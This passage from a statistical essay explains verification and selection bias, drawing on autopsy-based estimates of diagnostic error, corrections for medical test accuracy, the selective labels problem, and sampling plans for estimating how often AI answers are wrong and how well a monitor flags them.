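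The 2003 journal version of the review, *Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*, gives slightly different estimates across the whole range, all for a US hospital at about that time.

| Autopsy rate | Major errors among autopsied patients | Class I errors among autopsied patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 8.4% | 4.1% |

A threefold gap in major errors is large if the aim is to know how often doctors are wrong. A hospital that autopsied 5% of its dead and found major errors in 24.4% of those autopsies would overestimate its major error rate threefold if it applied that figure to all its deaths.

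The word makes more sense if it describes how well doctors choose which deaths to autopsy. Suppose 8.4% of deaths involve a major error and the hospital autopsies 5% of its dead. If doctors picked those deaths at random, 8.4% of the autopsies would reveal an error, and if they picked perfectly, all of them would. The estimate of 24.4% is about a sixth of the way from 8.4% to 100%. Shojania infers that doctors are overconfident in their ability to select the unresolved cases. Doctors can be overconfident in this way and still select well enough to badly distort the error rate.

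### How far to trust the extrapolation

Hospitals that autopsy most of their dead differ from the others in ways that could raise or lower the estimate, since autopsy rates were not assigned in an experiment.

Shojania and colleagues noted that the hospitals with high autopsy rates tended to be outside the US, where patients might have received fewer sophisticated tests. If so, those hospitals would make more errors for a reason unrelated to selection, and the regression would understate the effect of selection. The model adjusts for this only by separating US hospitals from all others. When the researchers used US studies alone, the odds of a major error fell by 9.9% per step (p = 0.06).

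On the other hand, a hospital that takes autopsies seriously may also be better at diagnosis, perhaps because its doctors learn from the results. Its low error rate would then look like the effect of less selection, and the regression would overstate the bias. AHRQ found no study that tested whether autopsy findings improve doctors' performance.

The kind of patient matters as well. The highest class I error rate in the collection, 32%, comes from a Baltimore nursing home that autopsied 3.5% of its dead. Doctors there may have sent only the most puzzling deaths to autopsy, or diagnosis in nursing homes may simply be worse, but 34 autopsies are too few to tell. Shojania and colleagues also suspect that hospitals with high error rates are less likely to do such studies or publish them.

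Following the same hospital over time avoids some of these problems. Zurich University Hospital autopsied about 90% of the patients in question throughout, and its major error rate fell from 30% in 1972 to 14% in 1992. In Boston, Goldman's team found no improvement between 1960 and 1980, but the autopsy rate had halved. At the university hospital in Kiel, Germany, the autopsy rate also fell, from 88% in 1959 to 36% in 1989, while the class I error rate rose from 7% to 11%.

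One would expect this pattern if diagnosis had improved at all three hospitals but increasingly selective autopsies had hidden the improvement in Boston and Kiel. But each sample had only 100 autopsies, so chance could explain some of the pattern, and Zurich's doctors may have improved more than the others.

The regression is least certain at its upper end, because only five of the series with major error rates had autopsy rates above 80%. Three were the Zurich samples, one came from a trauma center in Miami, and one from a newborn intensive care unit in India. None covered general patients at a US hospital, the group the 8.4% is supposed to describe.

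The statistical uncertainty is also large. If the major error rate is 22.9% when 5% of deaths are autopsied, the confidence interval for the 12% fall implies a rate of about 5% to 14% when all deaths are autopsied.

### Errors found and errors that exist

The error rate among autopsied patients falls as a hospital performs more autopsies, but the number of errors it finds generally rises.

At a hospital with a 5% autopsy rate, pathologists examine five of every 100 patients who die. They find a major error in 24.4% of those five, or 1.2 patients on average. If 8.4 of the 100 deaths involve a major error, the other 7.2 are among the 95 patients who had no autopsy, so about 85% of the errors stay undiscovered.

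The error rate among those 95 patients is 7.6%, less than a third of the rate among the five. Doctors are right that errors are less likely in the deaths they don't send to autopsy. But there are 19 times as many of those deaths, so together they contain about six times as many errors.

This result doesn't depend much on the exact extrapolation. About three-quarters of errors would go undiscovered if there were only 5 per 100 deaths, and 91% would if there were 14. If doctors chose which deaths to autopsy at random, 95% would go undiscovered.

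The same multiplication works for any autopsy rate. The table uses the AHRQ version of the model for a US hospital in 2000.

| Autopsy rate | Major errors among autopsied patients | Major errors found per 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.9% | 1.1 |
| 15% | 20.7% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 17.7% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 14.3% | 7.2 |
| 80% | 10.2% | 8.2 |
| 100% | 8.1% | 8.1 |

The last two rows can't both be right, because a hospital can't find fewer errors by autopsying all of its dead than by autopsying 80% of them. Taken literally, the model implies that the last fifth of patients had no missed diagnoses, which is hard to believe when Swedish doctors were wrong about at least 15% of the patients they felt sure of.

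The problem probably comes from the formula, which assumes that the odds of an error fall by the same proportion at every step. If the true decline levels off at high autopsy rates, there are more than 8 errors per 100 deaths, and more than 85% of them go undiscovered at a 5% autopsy rate.

### Selective or systematic autopsies

The difference between a rate per autopsy and a count per death matters in a current policy dispute. Marcoen and colleagues, who pooled 42 intensive care studies, also found that missed diagnoses were less frequent where autopsy rates were higher. They conclude that "a higher autopsy rate does not reveal more major diagnostic errors," and that hospitals should perform autopsies when doctors request them for clinical reasons, not systematically.

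The error rate here is the number of patients with a missed diagnosis divided by the number of autopsies. Autopsying a larger share of deaths does not reveal more errors per autopsy, but it can reveal many more errors in total. Shojania and colleagues compare three intensive care units that illustrate this. The table's last column is the product of the other two.

| Intensive care unit | Autopsy rate | Autopsies with an important missed diagnosis | Patients with a missed diagnosis found per 100 deaths |
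|---|---|---|---|
| British | 8% | 39% | 3 |
| French | 53% | 32% | 17 |
| Belgian | 93% | 26% | 24 |

The Belgian unit found the fewest missed diagnoses per autopsy, but nearly eight times as many per 100 deaths as the British unit. The units treated different patients, so their underlying error rates may also have differed. But the British unit autopsied only 8 of every 100 patients who died, so it could have found at most 8 missed diagnoses per 100 deaths, however many there were.

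One pair of results does fit the conclusion of Marcoen and colleagues. The Scottish district hospitals autopsied 25% of their dead and found major errors in 38% of those cases, while the Edinburgh teaching hospital autopsied 64% and found major errors in 15%. Both work out to between 9 and 10 major errors found per 100 deaths. If the hospitals were otherwise alike, the additional autopsies in Edinburgh would have found almost nothing. More likely, the teaching hospital made fewer errors. Doctors in the Scottish study tended not to request autopsies when they were confident of the diagnosis, but a quarter of the confident diagnoses in that study were wrong, so additional autopsies should have found more errors.

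Cost is a better argument for selective autopsies. In *Diagnostic Yield of the Autopsy* (1988), a letter about the Massachusetts study, Wells argued that a procedure is worth doing more often only if the knowledge it yields is worth the cost. Wells added that few physicians would learn anything new from hearing that doctors miss fungal infections and lung clots.

The regression gives this argument some support. Raising the autopsy rate from 5% to 30% would reveal a major error in about 17% of the additional autopsies, compared with only about 3% when raising it from 50% to 80%. The 3% is probably too low because of the model's problems at high autopsy rates, but additional autopsies do reveal errors less often as the rate rises if doctors have any ability to pick the cases likely to contain them. To find as many errors as possible with 50 autopsies, a hospital should start with the patients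 whose diagnoses its doctors doubt.

A hospital that wants to know its error rate should not choose which deaths to autopsy by how likely they are to involve a mistake. The better its doctors are at picking out mistakes, the further the error rate among autopsied patients will be from the rate among all deaths.

In 1991, according to Shojania and colleagues, Britain's Royal College of Pathologists suggested autopsying both all "problematic" deaths and a random 10% of the deaths in which nobody saw a problem. The random sample would show how often doctors are wrong when they suspect nothing. When the researchers asked their advisers about random selection in the US, one favored it, and others pointed to practical obstacles and difficulties with patients.

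If families refused consent as often as at the Dutch hospital, selecting 10% of deaths at random would lead to autopsies in only about 2% of deaths. Those autopsies would be a random sample only if refusals were unrelated to whether the diagnosis was right.

### Confident and unsure AI answers

Developers who check AI answers don't need a family's consent, so they can draw a random sample much more easily than a hospital can. Like hospitals, though, they have to choose which cases to check. The studies of doctors suggest that a model's confidence can help with that choice, but that its confident answers still need checking.

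Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and marks 500 of them as unsure. If its error rates matched those in Leiden, 46% of the unsure answers and 4% of the confident ones would be wrong. Reviewers would find 230 errors in the 500 unsure answers, but about 30 in 500 answers chosen at random from the full set.

But the 9,500 confident answers would contain another 380 errors, more than the 500 unsure answers would. Reviewers who read only the unsure answers couldn't know this. If the model were as overconfident as the Scottish doctors, and a quarter of its confident answers were wrong, those answers would contain 2,375 errors, and the unsure answers could look exactly the same. Reviewers could easily tell the two situations apart by reading a random sample of 300 confident answers, which would contain about 12 errors in the first and 75 in the second.

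Developers would also have to repeat the check, because the meaning of "confident" can change. *Death certification* compares 742 autopsies from 1975 with 833 from 1984. Doctors in 1984 were significantly more certain of the underlying cause of death, almost entirely because they were surer about heart and circulatory disease. The greater certainty wasn't justified, since false positives and false negatives were common in both years. Doctors were also less interested in autopsies by 1984, though autopsies could have shown them that they were wrong. A new version of a model could mark more of its answers as confident without getting more of them right. Reviewers who read only the unsure answers would then read fewer answers and find fewer errors.

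## Correcting an error rate when the checked cases were selected

An analyst who is given a selected set of checks can sometimes correct for the selection mathematically. Each method requires an assumption about the unchecked cases, and weaker assumptions leave a wider range of possible error rates.

Medical researchers have often skipped the correction. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies of diagnostic tests in major journals. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies on coronary artery disease.

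### Estimating each group separately

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and a monitor flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged answers and 90 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| Wrong among those checked | 150 | 3 | 153 |
| Error rate among those checked | 30% | 3.3% | 26% |

If the analyst pools all the checks, the model's error rate comes out as 153 out of 590, or 26%, and the monitor seems to have caught 150 of the 153 errors, a sensitivity of 98%. Both figures are far off because flagged answers make up 85% of the checks but only 10% of the answers.

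The remedy is to treat the flagged and unflagged answers as separate strata, meaning groups that the analyst estimates one at a time.

1. Among the flagged answers, 30% of those checked were wrong, so about 300 of all 1,000 are wrong.
2. Among the unflagged answers, 3 of 90 were wrong, so about 300 of all 9,000 are wrong.
3. Together that makes 600 wrong answers, an error rate of 6%.
4. The monitor flagged 300 of the 600, so its sensitivity is 50%.

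The correction changes the monitor's specificity just as much. Reviewers saw 437 right answers, of which the monitor had not flagged 87, or 20%. Scaling up the counts gives 8,700 unflagged out of 9,400 right answers, or 93%. Only the monitor's precision, 30%, needs no correction.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. Their formula for sensitivity is:

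Corrected sensitivity = (P × p) ÷ (P × p + N × n)

P is the total number of patients who tested positive, and N is the total number who tested negative. The lowercase letters are the shares of *checked* patients in each group who have the disease. For the 10,000 answers, the formula gives (1,000 × 0.30) ÷ (1,000 × 0.30 + 9,000 × 0.033), which is 50%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors screen 500 patients for cancer with a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction for verification bias, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%, so the scan misses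 many more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than it appeared to.

The correction assumes that within each stratum, the checked and unchecked cases have the same error rate. That holds if a computer drew the 90 unflagged answers at random, but not if a reviewer chose them because they looked odd or were short.

If several recorded signals influenced which cases were checked, the analyst can make a stratum for every combination of them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for patients who had three screening tests. Three yes-or-no results give eight strata, and some may contain hardly any checked patients.

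### How much depends on three errors

Each unflagged answer that reviewers checked represents 100 answers. If they had happened to find two errors instead of three, the estimated error rate would be 5% and the monitor's estimated sensitivity would be 60%. With four errors, the estimates would be 7% and 43%. With none, the monitor would appear to catch every error.

Finding 3 errors in 90 random checks is compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 9.4% (a 95% confidence interval). The 9,000 unflagged answers could therefore contain between about 60 and 850 errors. Adding the 300 flagged errors gives an overall error rate between 3.6% and 11.5%, and a sensitivity between 26% and 83%. The 500 checks on flagged answers add little uncertainty by comparison.

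Cronin and Vickers simulated the same problem in a screening program of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. They generated the data, so they knew exactly how well the test ranked sick people above healthy ones. It scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. They then hid the true disease status of 90% of the people. Each person's chance of being checked depended only on their test result, as the correction requires.

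Five corrected estimates from the same 5,000 people ranged from 0.55, hardly better than chance, to 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged close to the true value, but their 95% confidence intervals contained it only 77% of the time. The estimates varied about as much as one would expect in a study of 100 people with every case checked.

Checking more people helped only if it found more of the cases that the test had missed. In one version of the simulation, the researchers checked 60% of the people but almost none of those with low test results, and the intervals did even worse.

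This problem has occurred in published studies. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a virus test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of the 435 women in the study, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no cancers that the test had missed. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans in 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases, and seven fewer would have raised its corrected sensitivity only from 65% to 68%.

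AI makes such lopsided data more common, because a model can label far more records than anyone will read. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model wrongly flagged less than 1% of the postings that didn't, so a check of flagged postings would have made its labels look excellent. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. To measure the misses, Farahat had to read unflagged postings, and in the largest stratum each one read could represent 300.

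The model also tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. An analyst who relied on the model's labels would have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Labeling more postings with the same model would not have reduced that error. Farahat corrected it by reading a random sample of both flagged and unflagged postings in every stratum.

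### Weighting by the chance of a check

A more general method, called inverse-probability weighting, gives each checked case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being checked.

Estimated error rate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of (y ÷ π) over all checked cases

N is the number of all cases. For each checked case, y is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, and π is the chance that it would be checked. In the example, a flagged answer had a 1 in 2 chance of being checked, so it gets a weight of 2. An unflagged answer had a 1 in 100 chance, so it gets a weight of 100. The 150 flagged errors count as 300 and the 3 unflagged errors also count as 300, for a total of 600, which is again 6% of all cases.

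Weighting gives the same answer here as using strata, but it also works when every case has a different chance of being checked. A company might check long answers more often than short ones, and medical answers more often than recipes. If software drew the cases, the company knows each chance exactly. If people picked them, the analyst has to estimate the chances from past choices, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result.

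The method needs two conditions. Which cases are checked must depend only on recorded facts and chance, and every case must have a nonzero probability of being checked, which statisticians call overlap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses both conditions to obtain a single figure for an algorithm's performance. If the person deciding knew something not in the records, it derives only a range.

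Overlap fails if, for example, 500 of the answers are in Finnish and no reviewer reads Finnish. Weighting can't fix that, because none of the checked answers can stand in for the Finnish ones. Weighting also causes trouble when an answer's chance of being checked is tiny. A wrong answer that had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being checked counts as 5,000 errors and dominates the estimate.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that one can't expect overlap when experts choose the cases, since they may consistently pass over the same ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a proposed workaround, which fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that any case several experts would consistently reject would have had a negative outcome.

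For autopsies, that would mean assuming a diagnosis was right whenever every doctor would have thought an autopsy unnecessary. But the Swedish autopsies showed that doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis can still be wrong.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

A simulation in the ECG study by Schubert and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows how weighting fails when the choice of whom to test depends on something the data don't record. In real hospital data, the study's models had done well at ranking the 2,157 patients who had an invasive heart test, but had ranked the 42,671 untested patients worse than chance. The untested group was about 20 times as large as the group the models were trained on.

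In the simulation, some disease shows up on the ECG and some doesn't. Hidden disease usually comes with another warning sign, such as a blood result, which is available to the doctor but not to the AI model. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign, but only 5% of patients with neither the warning sign nor a suspicious ECG.

When hidden disease accounts for 70% of all disease, the simulation's settings imply these rates.

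| Share of patients with the disease | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

Among patients with the most normal ECGs, those with hidden disease are six times as likely to be tested as those without it. This selection reverses the relationship between ECG and disease among tested patients. A model trained on them can therefore estimate their risk perfectly and still rank untested patients in the reverse order of risk.

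Schubert and colleagues then tried to correct the model with weights. When they estimated each patient's chance of being tested from the ECG alone, the model scored 0.38 among untested patients with or without the weights. All patients with the same ECG got the same weight, so the disease rate among tested patients with that ECG stayed the same. When they used the true chances, which also depended on the warning sign, the score rose to 0.64.

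The model still used only the ECG as input. The warning sign was needed only to calculate the weights, so a hospital could correct the training data if it recorded why doctors ordered each test, even if the finished model never used those reasons.

Training only on the disease that is visible on an ECG also raised the score to 0.64 in the simulation, and the real data fit this explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained another model to recognize unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that often leaves the ECG normal. They applied it to untested patients and checked its predictions against serious cardiac events within 30 days, again using these in place of the missing diagnosis. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 34% had such an event, compared with 6% in the tenth with the highest.

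### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates without assuming anything about the unchecked cases. Reviewers found 153 errors among the 10,000 answers and left 9,410 unchecked. If all the unchecked answers are right, the error rate is 1.5%, and if they are all wrong, it is 96%.

Lowest error rate = errors found ÷ all cases

Highest error rate = (errors found + unchecked cases) ÷ all cases

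The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the error rate always equals the share of unchecked answers. These bounds hold however the reviewers chose which answers to check, provided the checks are right, but they are nearly useless when few of the answers are checked. For the monitor's sensitivity, the bounds run from under 2% to over 99%.

Adding one believable assumption can narrow the bounds a lot. Suppose the flagged answers that reviewers checked were a random sample of the 1,000 flagged, so about 300 of the 1,000 are wrong, but nobody knows how reviewers picked the 90 unflagged answers they checked. If the unchecked unflagged answers are wrong no more often than flagged ones, the overall error rate must be between about 3% and 30%. That range is still wide, but it rules out a 1% error rate without assuming anything about how reviewers chose the 90.

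The same reasoning applies to autopsies. If a hospital autopsies 5% of its dead and finds a major error in 24.4% of those cases, the rate of major errors among all deaths is between 1.2% and 96%. If doctors are right that these errors are less common among the other deaths, the upper bound falls to 24.4%.

### Varying the assumption

Worst-case bounds include possibilities that nobody believes, such as every unchecked answer being wrong. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead asks how the result would change if the unchecked cases differed from the checked ones by a stated amount. (The name has nothing to do with a monitor's sensitivity.)

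Let *k* be the error rate among unflagged answers that were not checked, divided by the 3.3% rate among those that were. If *k* is 1, selection within this stratum did not bias the estimate. If reviewers were good at picking suspicious answers, *k* is below 1. If they picked answers that were easy to check, and these were also easy for the model, *k* is above 1.

Wrong unflagged answers = 3 + 8,910 × *k* × 0.033

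| *k* | Overall error rate | Monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 66% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 33% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 25% |

The analyst can't estimate *k* from the checks, because it depends on answers nobody has read, and so has to argue for a plausible range from other evidence. Autopsies offer one reference point. At a hospital that autopsies 5% of its dead, the regression on autopsy rates implies that the error rate among the other deaths is just under a third of the rate among the autopsied ones, so *k* is about 0.3. The overall AI error rate would be about 4% if reviewers were as good at choosing which answers to check as those doctors were at choosing which deaths to autopsy, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

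Working backwards from a decision is often more useful. Suppose the company has promised an error rate below 10%. If we take the 3 errors in 90 at face value, the company keeps that promise unless the unchecked unflagged answers are wrong more than about 2.3 times as often as the checked ones. People who know how the reviewers worked can judge whether that is likely. But 2.3 is not a reliable safety margin, because with only three errors found, the rate could exceed 10% even if *k* is exactly 1.

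### Missed tears in the aorta

The 2005 paper by Shojania and colleagues combined several of these ideas to estimate how often doctors miss a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. In one set of hospital data, doctors diagnosed the tear in 77 living patients, and pathologists found 6 more cases at autopsy. The doctors' apparent sensitivity was 77 out of 83, or 93%.

The hospital autopsied about 14% of the patients who died there, so most missed cases would have gone undiscovered. Shojania and colleagues corrected for this in three steps.

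1. They divided the 6 cases by 0.14, which gives 43 missed cases among all deaths. This is inverse-probability weighting, and it would be right if autopsies were random.
2. They reduced the 43 to allow for doctors sending more doubtful cases to autopsy. Their regression predicted a major error rate of 26% at this autopsy rate and 10% if the hospital autopsied everyone. They multiplied 43 by 10/26, which leaves about 16 missed cases.
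3. They recalculated the sensitivity as 77 out of 77 + 16, or about 82%.

Without the second step, the sensitivity would be 64%, so the result depends heavily on the regression, and the 10% comes from the end where the regression is least certain. The corrected sensitivity would be 90% if the true figure there were 5%, and 77% if the true figure were 14%.

The second step also applies a pattern found for major errors in general to a single disease. Shojania and colleagues think this is reasonable because the diseases they studied are common in autopsy research. But a torn aorta can kill suddenly, and a sudden death might prompt an autopsy more often than a missed pneumonia would. If so, the 6 cases represent fewer undiscovered ones than calculated.

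The corrected sensitivity also depends on chance. A hospital that finds 6 cases could by chance have found anywhere from about 2 to 13, and that variation alone puts the corrected sensitivity between about 68% and 93%. The paper notes that its corrected figure lies outside the confidence interval for the apparent sensitivity, but the corrected figure's own interval reaches up to the original 93%.

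Other simplifications make the doctors look better than they were. The researchers counted every diagnosis made during life as correct, even if it came late or by luck. They also ignored missed cases in patients who died at home or in another hospital.

The calculation becomes unstable when autopsies are rare. For tuberculosis, the researchers used 3,102 cases reported in San Francisco, of which 120 were found only after death, giving an apparent sensitivity of 96%. Nobody had recorded the autopsy rate for these patients. The corrected sensitivity was 83% using the national autopsy rate of 7%, and 91% using the 17% rate at the city's main public hospital.

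For lower autopsy rates, the paper contradicts itself. Its results section gives a corrected sensitivity of 42% at an autopsy rate of 3% and 68% at 5%, but its discussion gives 68% and 77%. The discussion's figures seem to be right. Repeating the three steps with the correction factor for aortic tears gives 66% and 76%, while 42% is close to the result at 3% if the second step is left out. Even with the discussion's figures, raising the assumed autopsy rate by two percentage points raises the corrected sensitivity by nine. Shojania and colleagues conclude that autopsy rates below 10% "simply do not permit reliable assessment" of doctors' diagnoses.

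The figures for blood clots in the lungs also differ between the abstract and the text. The correction lowers the sensitivity from 97% to 91% in the abstract, but only to 94% in the text, with a plausible range down to 90%. Either way, the correction is smaller than for the other two diseases.

### Judges, loan officers and reviewers

Another approach, from research on bail, relies on differences in how readily people let an outcome become known. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare algorithms with judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. The court can find out whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases that person.

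D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could easily evaluate an AI system when it would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. It couldn't do this when the AI would have approved a loan that the officer refused, because no loan had been made.

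Judges differ in leniency, and in some places cases reach them more or less at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these two facts to compare algorithms with judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. An algorithm can rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and remove the 20 riskiest, leaving 70 people whose outcomes the court already knows. If 8 of them failed to return, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction, and they found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

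Contraction can't show how an algorithm would perform if it released more people than the most lenient judge. It is also unreliable if the judges see different kinds of defendants, since the strict judge may have had harder cases. Comparisons of hospitals with high and low autopsy rates have the same weakness.

AI companies could easily assign answers to reviewers at random, which hospitals can't do with their cases. In this invented example, two reviewers receive similar sets of answers, and each chooses which ones to check.

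| Per 100 answers received | Checked and wrong | Checked and right | Not checked | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, who looks for suspicious answers | 12 | 8 | 80 | 12–92% |
| Reviewer B, who checks many ordinary answers | 5 | 45 | 50 | 5–55% |

The two sets differ only by chance, so they should have the same error rate. Reviewer A's results show that this rate is at least 12%. Reviewer B's show that at least 45% of answers are right, so the error rate is at most 55%. Combining the two results gives a range of 12–55%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing why the reviewers opened the answers they did.

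D'Amour explains a similar result for loans that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved in 2025. To judge an AI system that has never made a real decision, they take the repaid loans from one group of officers and the defaults from another. This gives a narrower range than comparing the system with only the most lenient officers.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also proved that a randomized trial can reveal the exact difference between two groups of human decision-makers, such as loan officers with and without AI advice. Suppose that, per 100 applicants, officers without advice approve 6 loans that end in default and officers with advice approve 4. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of applicants who would default, so the advised officers must have refused two more of them. Nobody needs to know how many such applicants there were. A company can therefore learn which of two review processes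 is better without knowing either one's error rate, provided the processes differ only in which cases they let through and the outcomes of those cases become known.

### Selection before the study begins

Researchers can also check every case in a study and still have a selected sample if someone chose the cases beforehand. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much this can affect a comparison of an AI with doctors.

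*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI has to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. The published diagnosis serves as the ground truth, so no outcomes are missing, but cases published in the journal are not typical.

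The 2026 study added a set of more typical emergency cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the results were as follows.

| Correct diagnoses | AI system | Physicians | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hard cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The AI did about equally well on the published and typical cases, while the physicians did better on the typical ones. The AI was far ahead on both, but estimating its lead on typical cases from the published ones alone would have overstated it by 14 percentage points.

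The choice of physicians matters too. The 36% is for generalists who could use textbooks and search the internet. Park (2026), a Korean news report on the study, gives 22% for physicians without such help and cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard.

Neither lead can be applied directly to a hospital's patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes. Physicians got fewer than half of the emergency cases right, so even those cases may have been harder than ordinary practice, or the scoring may have been stricter.

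Reweighting would require knowing what share of a hospital's patients resemble each set, and how accurately the AI and the doctors diagnose patients who resemble neither. If one patient in ten were as hard to diagnose as the emergency cases, and both the AI and the doctors diagnosed all the others correctly, the AI's lead across all patients would be about 3 percentage points.

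## Choosing which AI outputs to check

A company that hasn't yet chosen which AI answers to check can avoid most of the bias by setting in advance the probability that reviewers will read each answer. If reviewers have already checked a biased selection, an analyst can only try to correct the estimated error rate.

In the same example of 10,000 answers, the monitor flags 1,000, of which 300 are wrong. The 9,000 it doesn't flag include another 300 wrong answers, so the overall error rate is 6%. A real company wouldn't know these figures, but we can use them to work out how well each plan would do with 590 checks.

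### Four ways to spend 590 checks

A simple random sample gives every answer the same chance of being checked. The estimated error rate is the share of checked answers that are wrong. The variance of this estimate depends on the true error rate, *p*, and the number of checks, *n*.

Variance = *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Here it is about 1.0 percentage point, so the estimate would usually fall between 4% and 8%. This design works even if the monitor is useless. But reviewers would find only about 35 errors and would probably see no example of a mistake that occurs in three of the 10,000 answers.

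If reviewers spend all 590 checks on flagged answers, they find about 177 errors. The share that are wrong estimates the monitor's precision.

Variance = precision × (1 − precision) ÷ *n* × (1 − *n* ÷ number flagged)

The last factor matters because reviewers read more than half of the flagged answers. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the company learns that close to 30% of flagged answers are wrong, which means at least 3% of all answers are wrong. It learns nothing about the error rate among unflagged answers, just as reviewers who read only a model's low-confidence answers learn nothing about its other answers.

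Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each group and, as before, averages the groups' error rates, *p*, weighted by each group's share of all answers, *W*.

Estimated error rate = sum of *W* × *p*

Variance = sum of *W*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

In the second formula, *n* is the number of checks in that group. With the earlier split of 500 flagged and 90 unflagged answers, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and nearly 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged answers. A simple random sample of only about 190 answers would have been as precise.

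In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to split checks among groups to minimize the variance of the estimate. Each group gets checks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For right-or-wrong answers, that standard deviation is √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate.

- Flagged: 1,000 × 0.458 = 458
- Unflagged: 9,000 × 0.180 = 1,616

The flagged answers should therefore get 458 ÷ 2,074 of the checks, or about 130, and the unflagged answers about 460. The standard error falls to about 0.85 points. A simple random sample would need about 770 answers to match that. A rare mistake scattered among the unflagged answers is still about as hard to find as before, because the checks within that group are chosen at random.

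Importance sampling gives each answer its own chance of a check, usually based on a risk score. Each error then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, as in the weighting method used earlier to correct selected checks. If *q* is the probability that a single draw picks a given answer, *N* is the number of answers, and *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

Estimated error rate = (1 ÷ *n*) × sum over the checked answers of *y* ÷ (*N* × *q*)

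Variance = (1 ÷ *n*) × [sum over all answers of *y* ÷ (*N*² × *q*) − *p*²]

If the only information is whether the monitor flagged an answer, importance sampling has a standard error of about 0.87 points. This is slightly worse than Neyman's split because it leaves the number of checks in each group to chance. Importance sampling does better with a finer score. If the score also identified 900 unflagged answers that contained 225 of the 300 missed errors, the standard error could fall to about 0.7 points, and reviewers would find more than 90 errors.

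Reviewers can't use importance sampling to learn about answers that have no chance of being drawn, and the results can be misleading for answers that have only a tiny chance. Suppose 5,000 answers look so safe that only six of the 590 draws are expected to come from them, but 100 of them are wrong. With six draws, reviewers would find none of these errors about 89% of the time. The estimated error rate would then be one percentage point too low, and reviewers couldn't tell from the sample. In most of the remaining cases they would find one error, which would count as 833 and add more than eight points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but a company usually has only one.

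### Estimating the rate or finding errors

The split that gives the best estimate of the error rate isn't the one that finds the most errors.

| Plan | Flagged and unflagged answers checked | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only flagged | 590 and 0 | 177 | No estimate |
| Earlier split | 500 and 90 | 153 | 1.7 points |
| Equal split | 295 and 295 | 98 | 1.0 points |
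| Neyman's split | 130 and 460 | 54 | 0.85 points |
| Simple random sample | About 59 and 531 | 35 | 1.0 points |

Checking one more unflagged answer would reduce the variance of the estimated overall error rate nearly 400 times as much as checking one more flagged answer, even though a flagged answer is nine times as likely to be wrong. The company has checked 500 flagged answers, so it knows their error rate well, and they make up only a tenth of the total.

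The equal split is a good compromise in this example. It is as precise as a simple random sample but finds almost three times as many errors. Making each answer's chance of being checked proportional to its probability of being wrong gives the same split, because each group here contains half of all errors.

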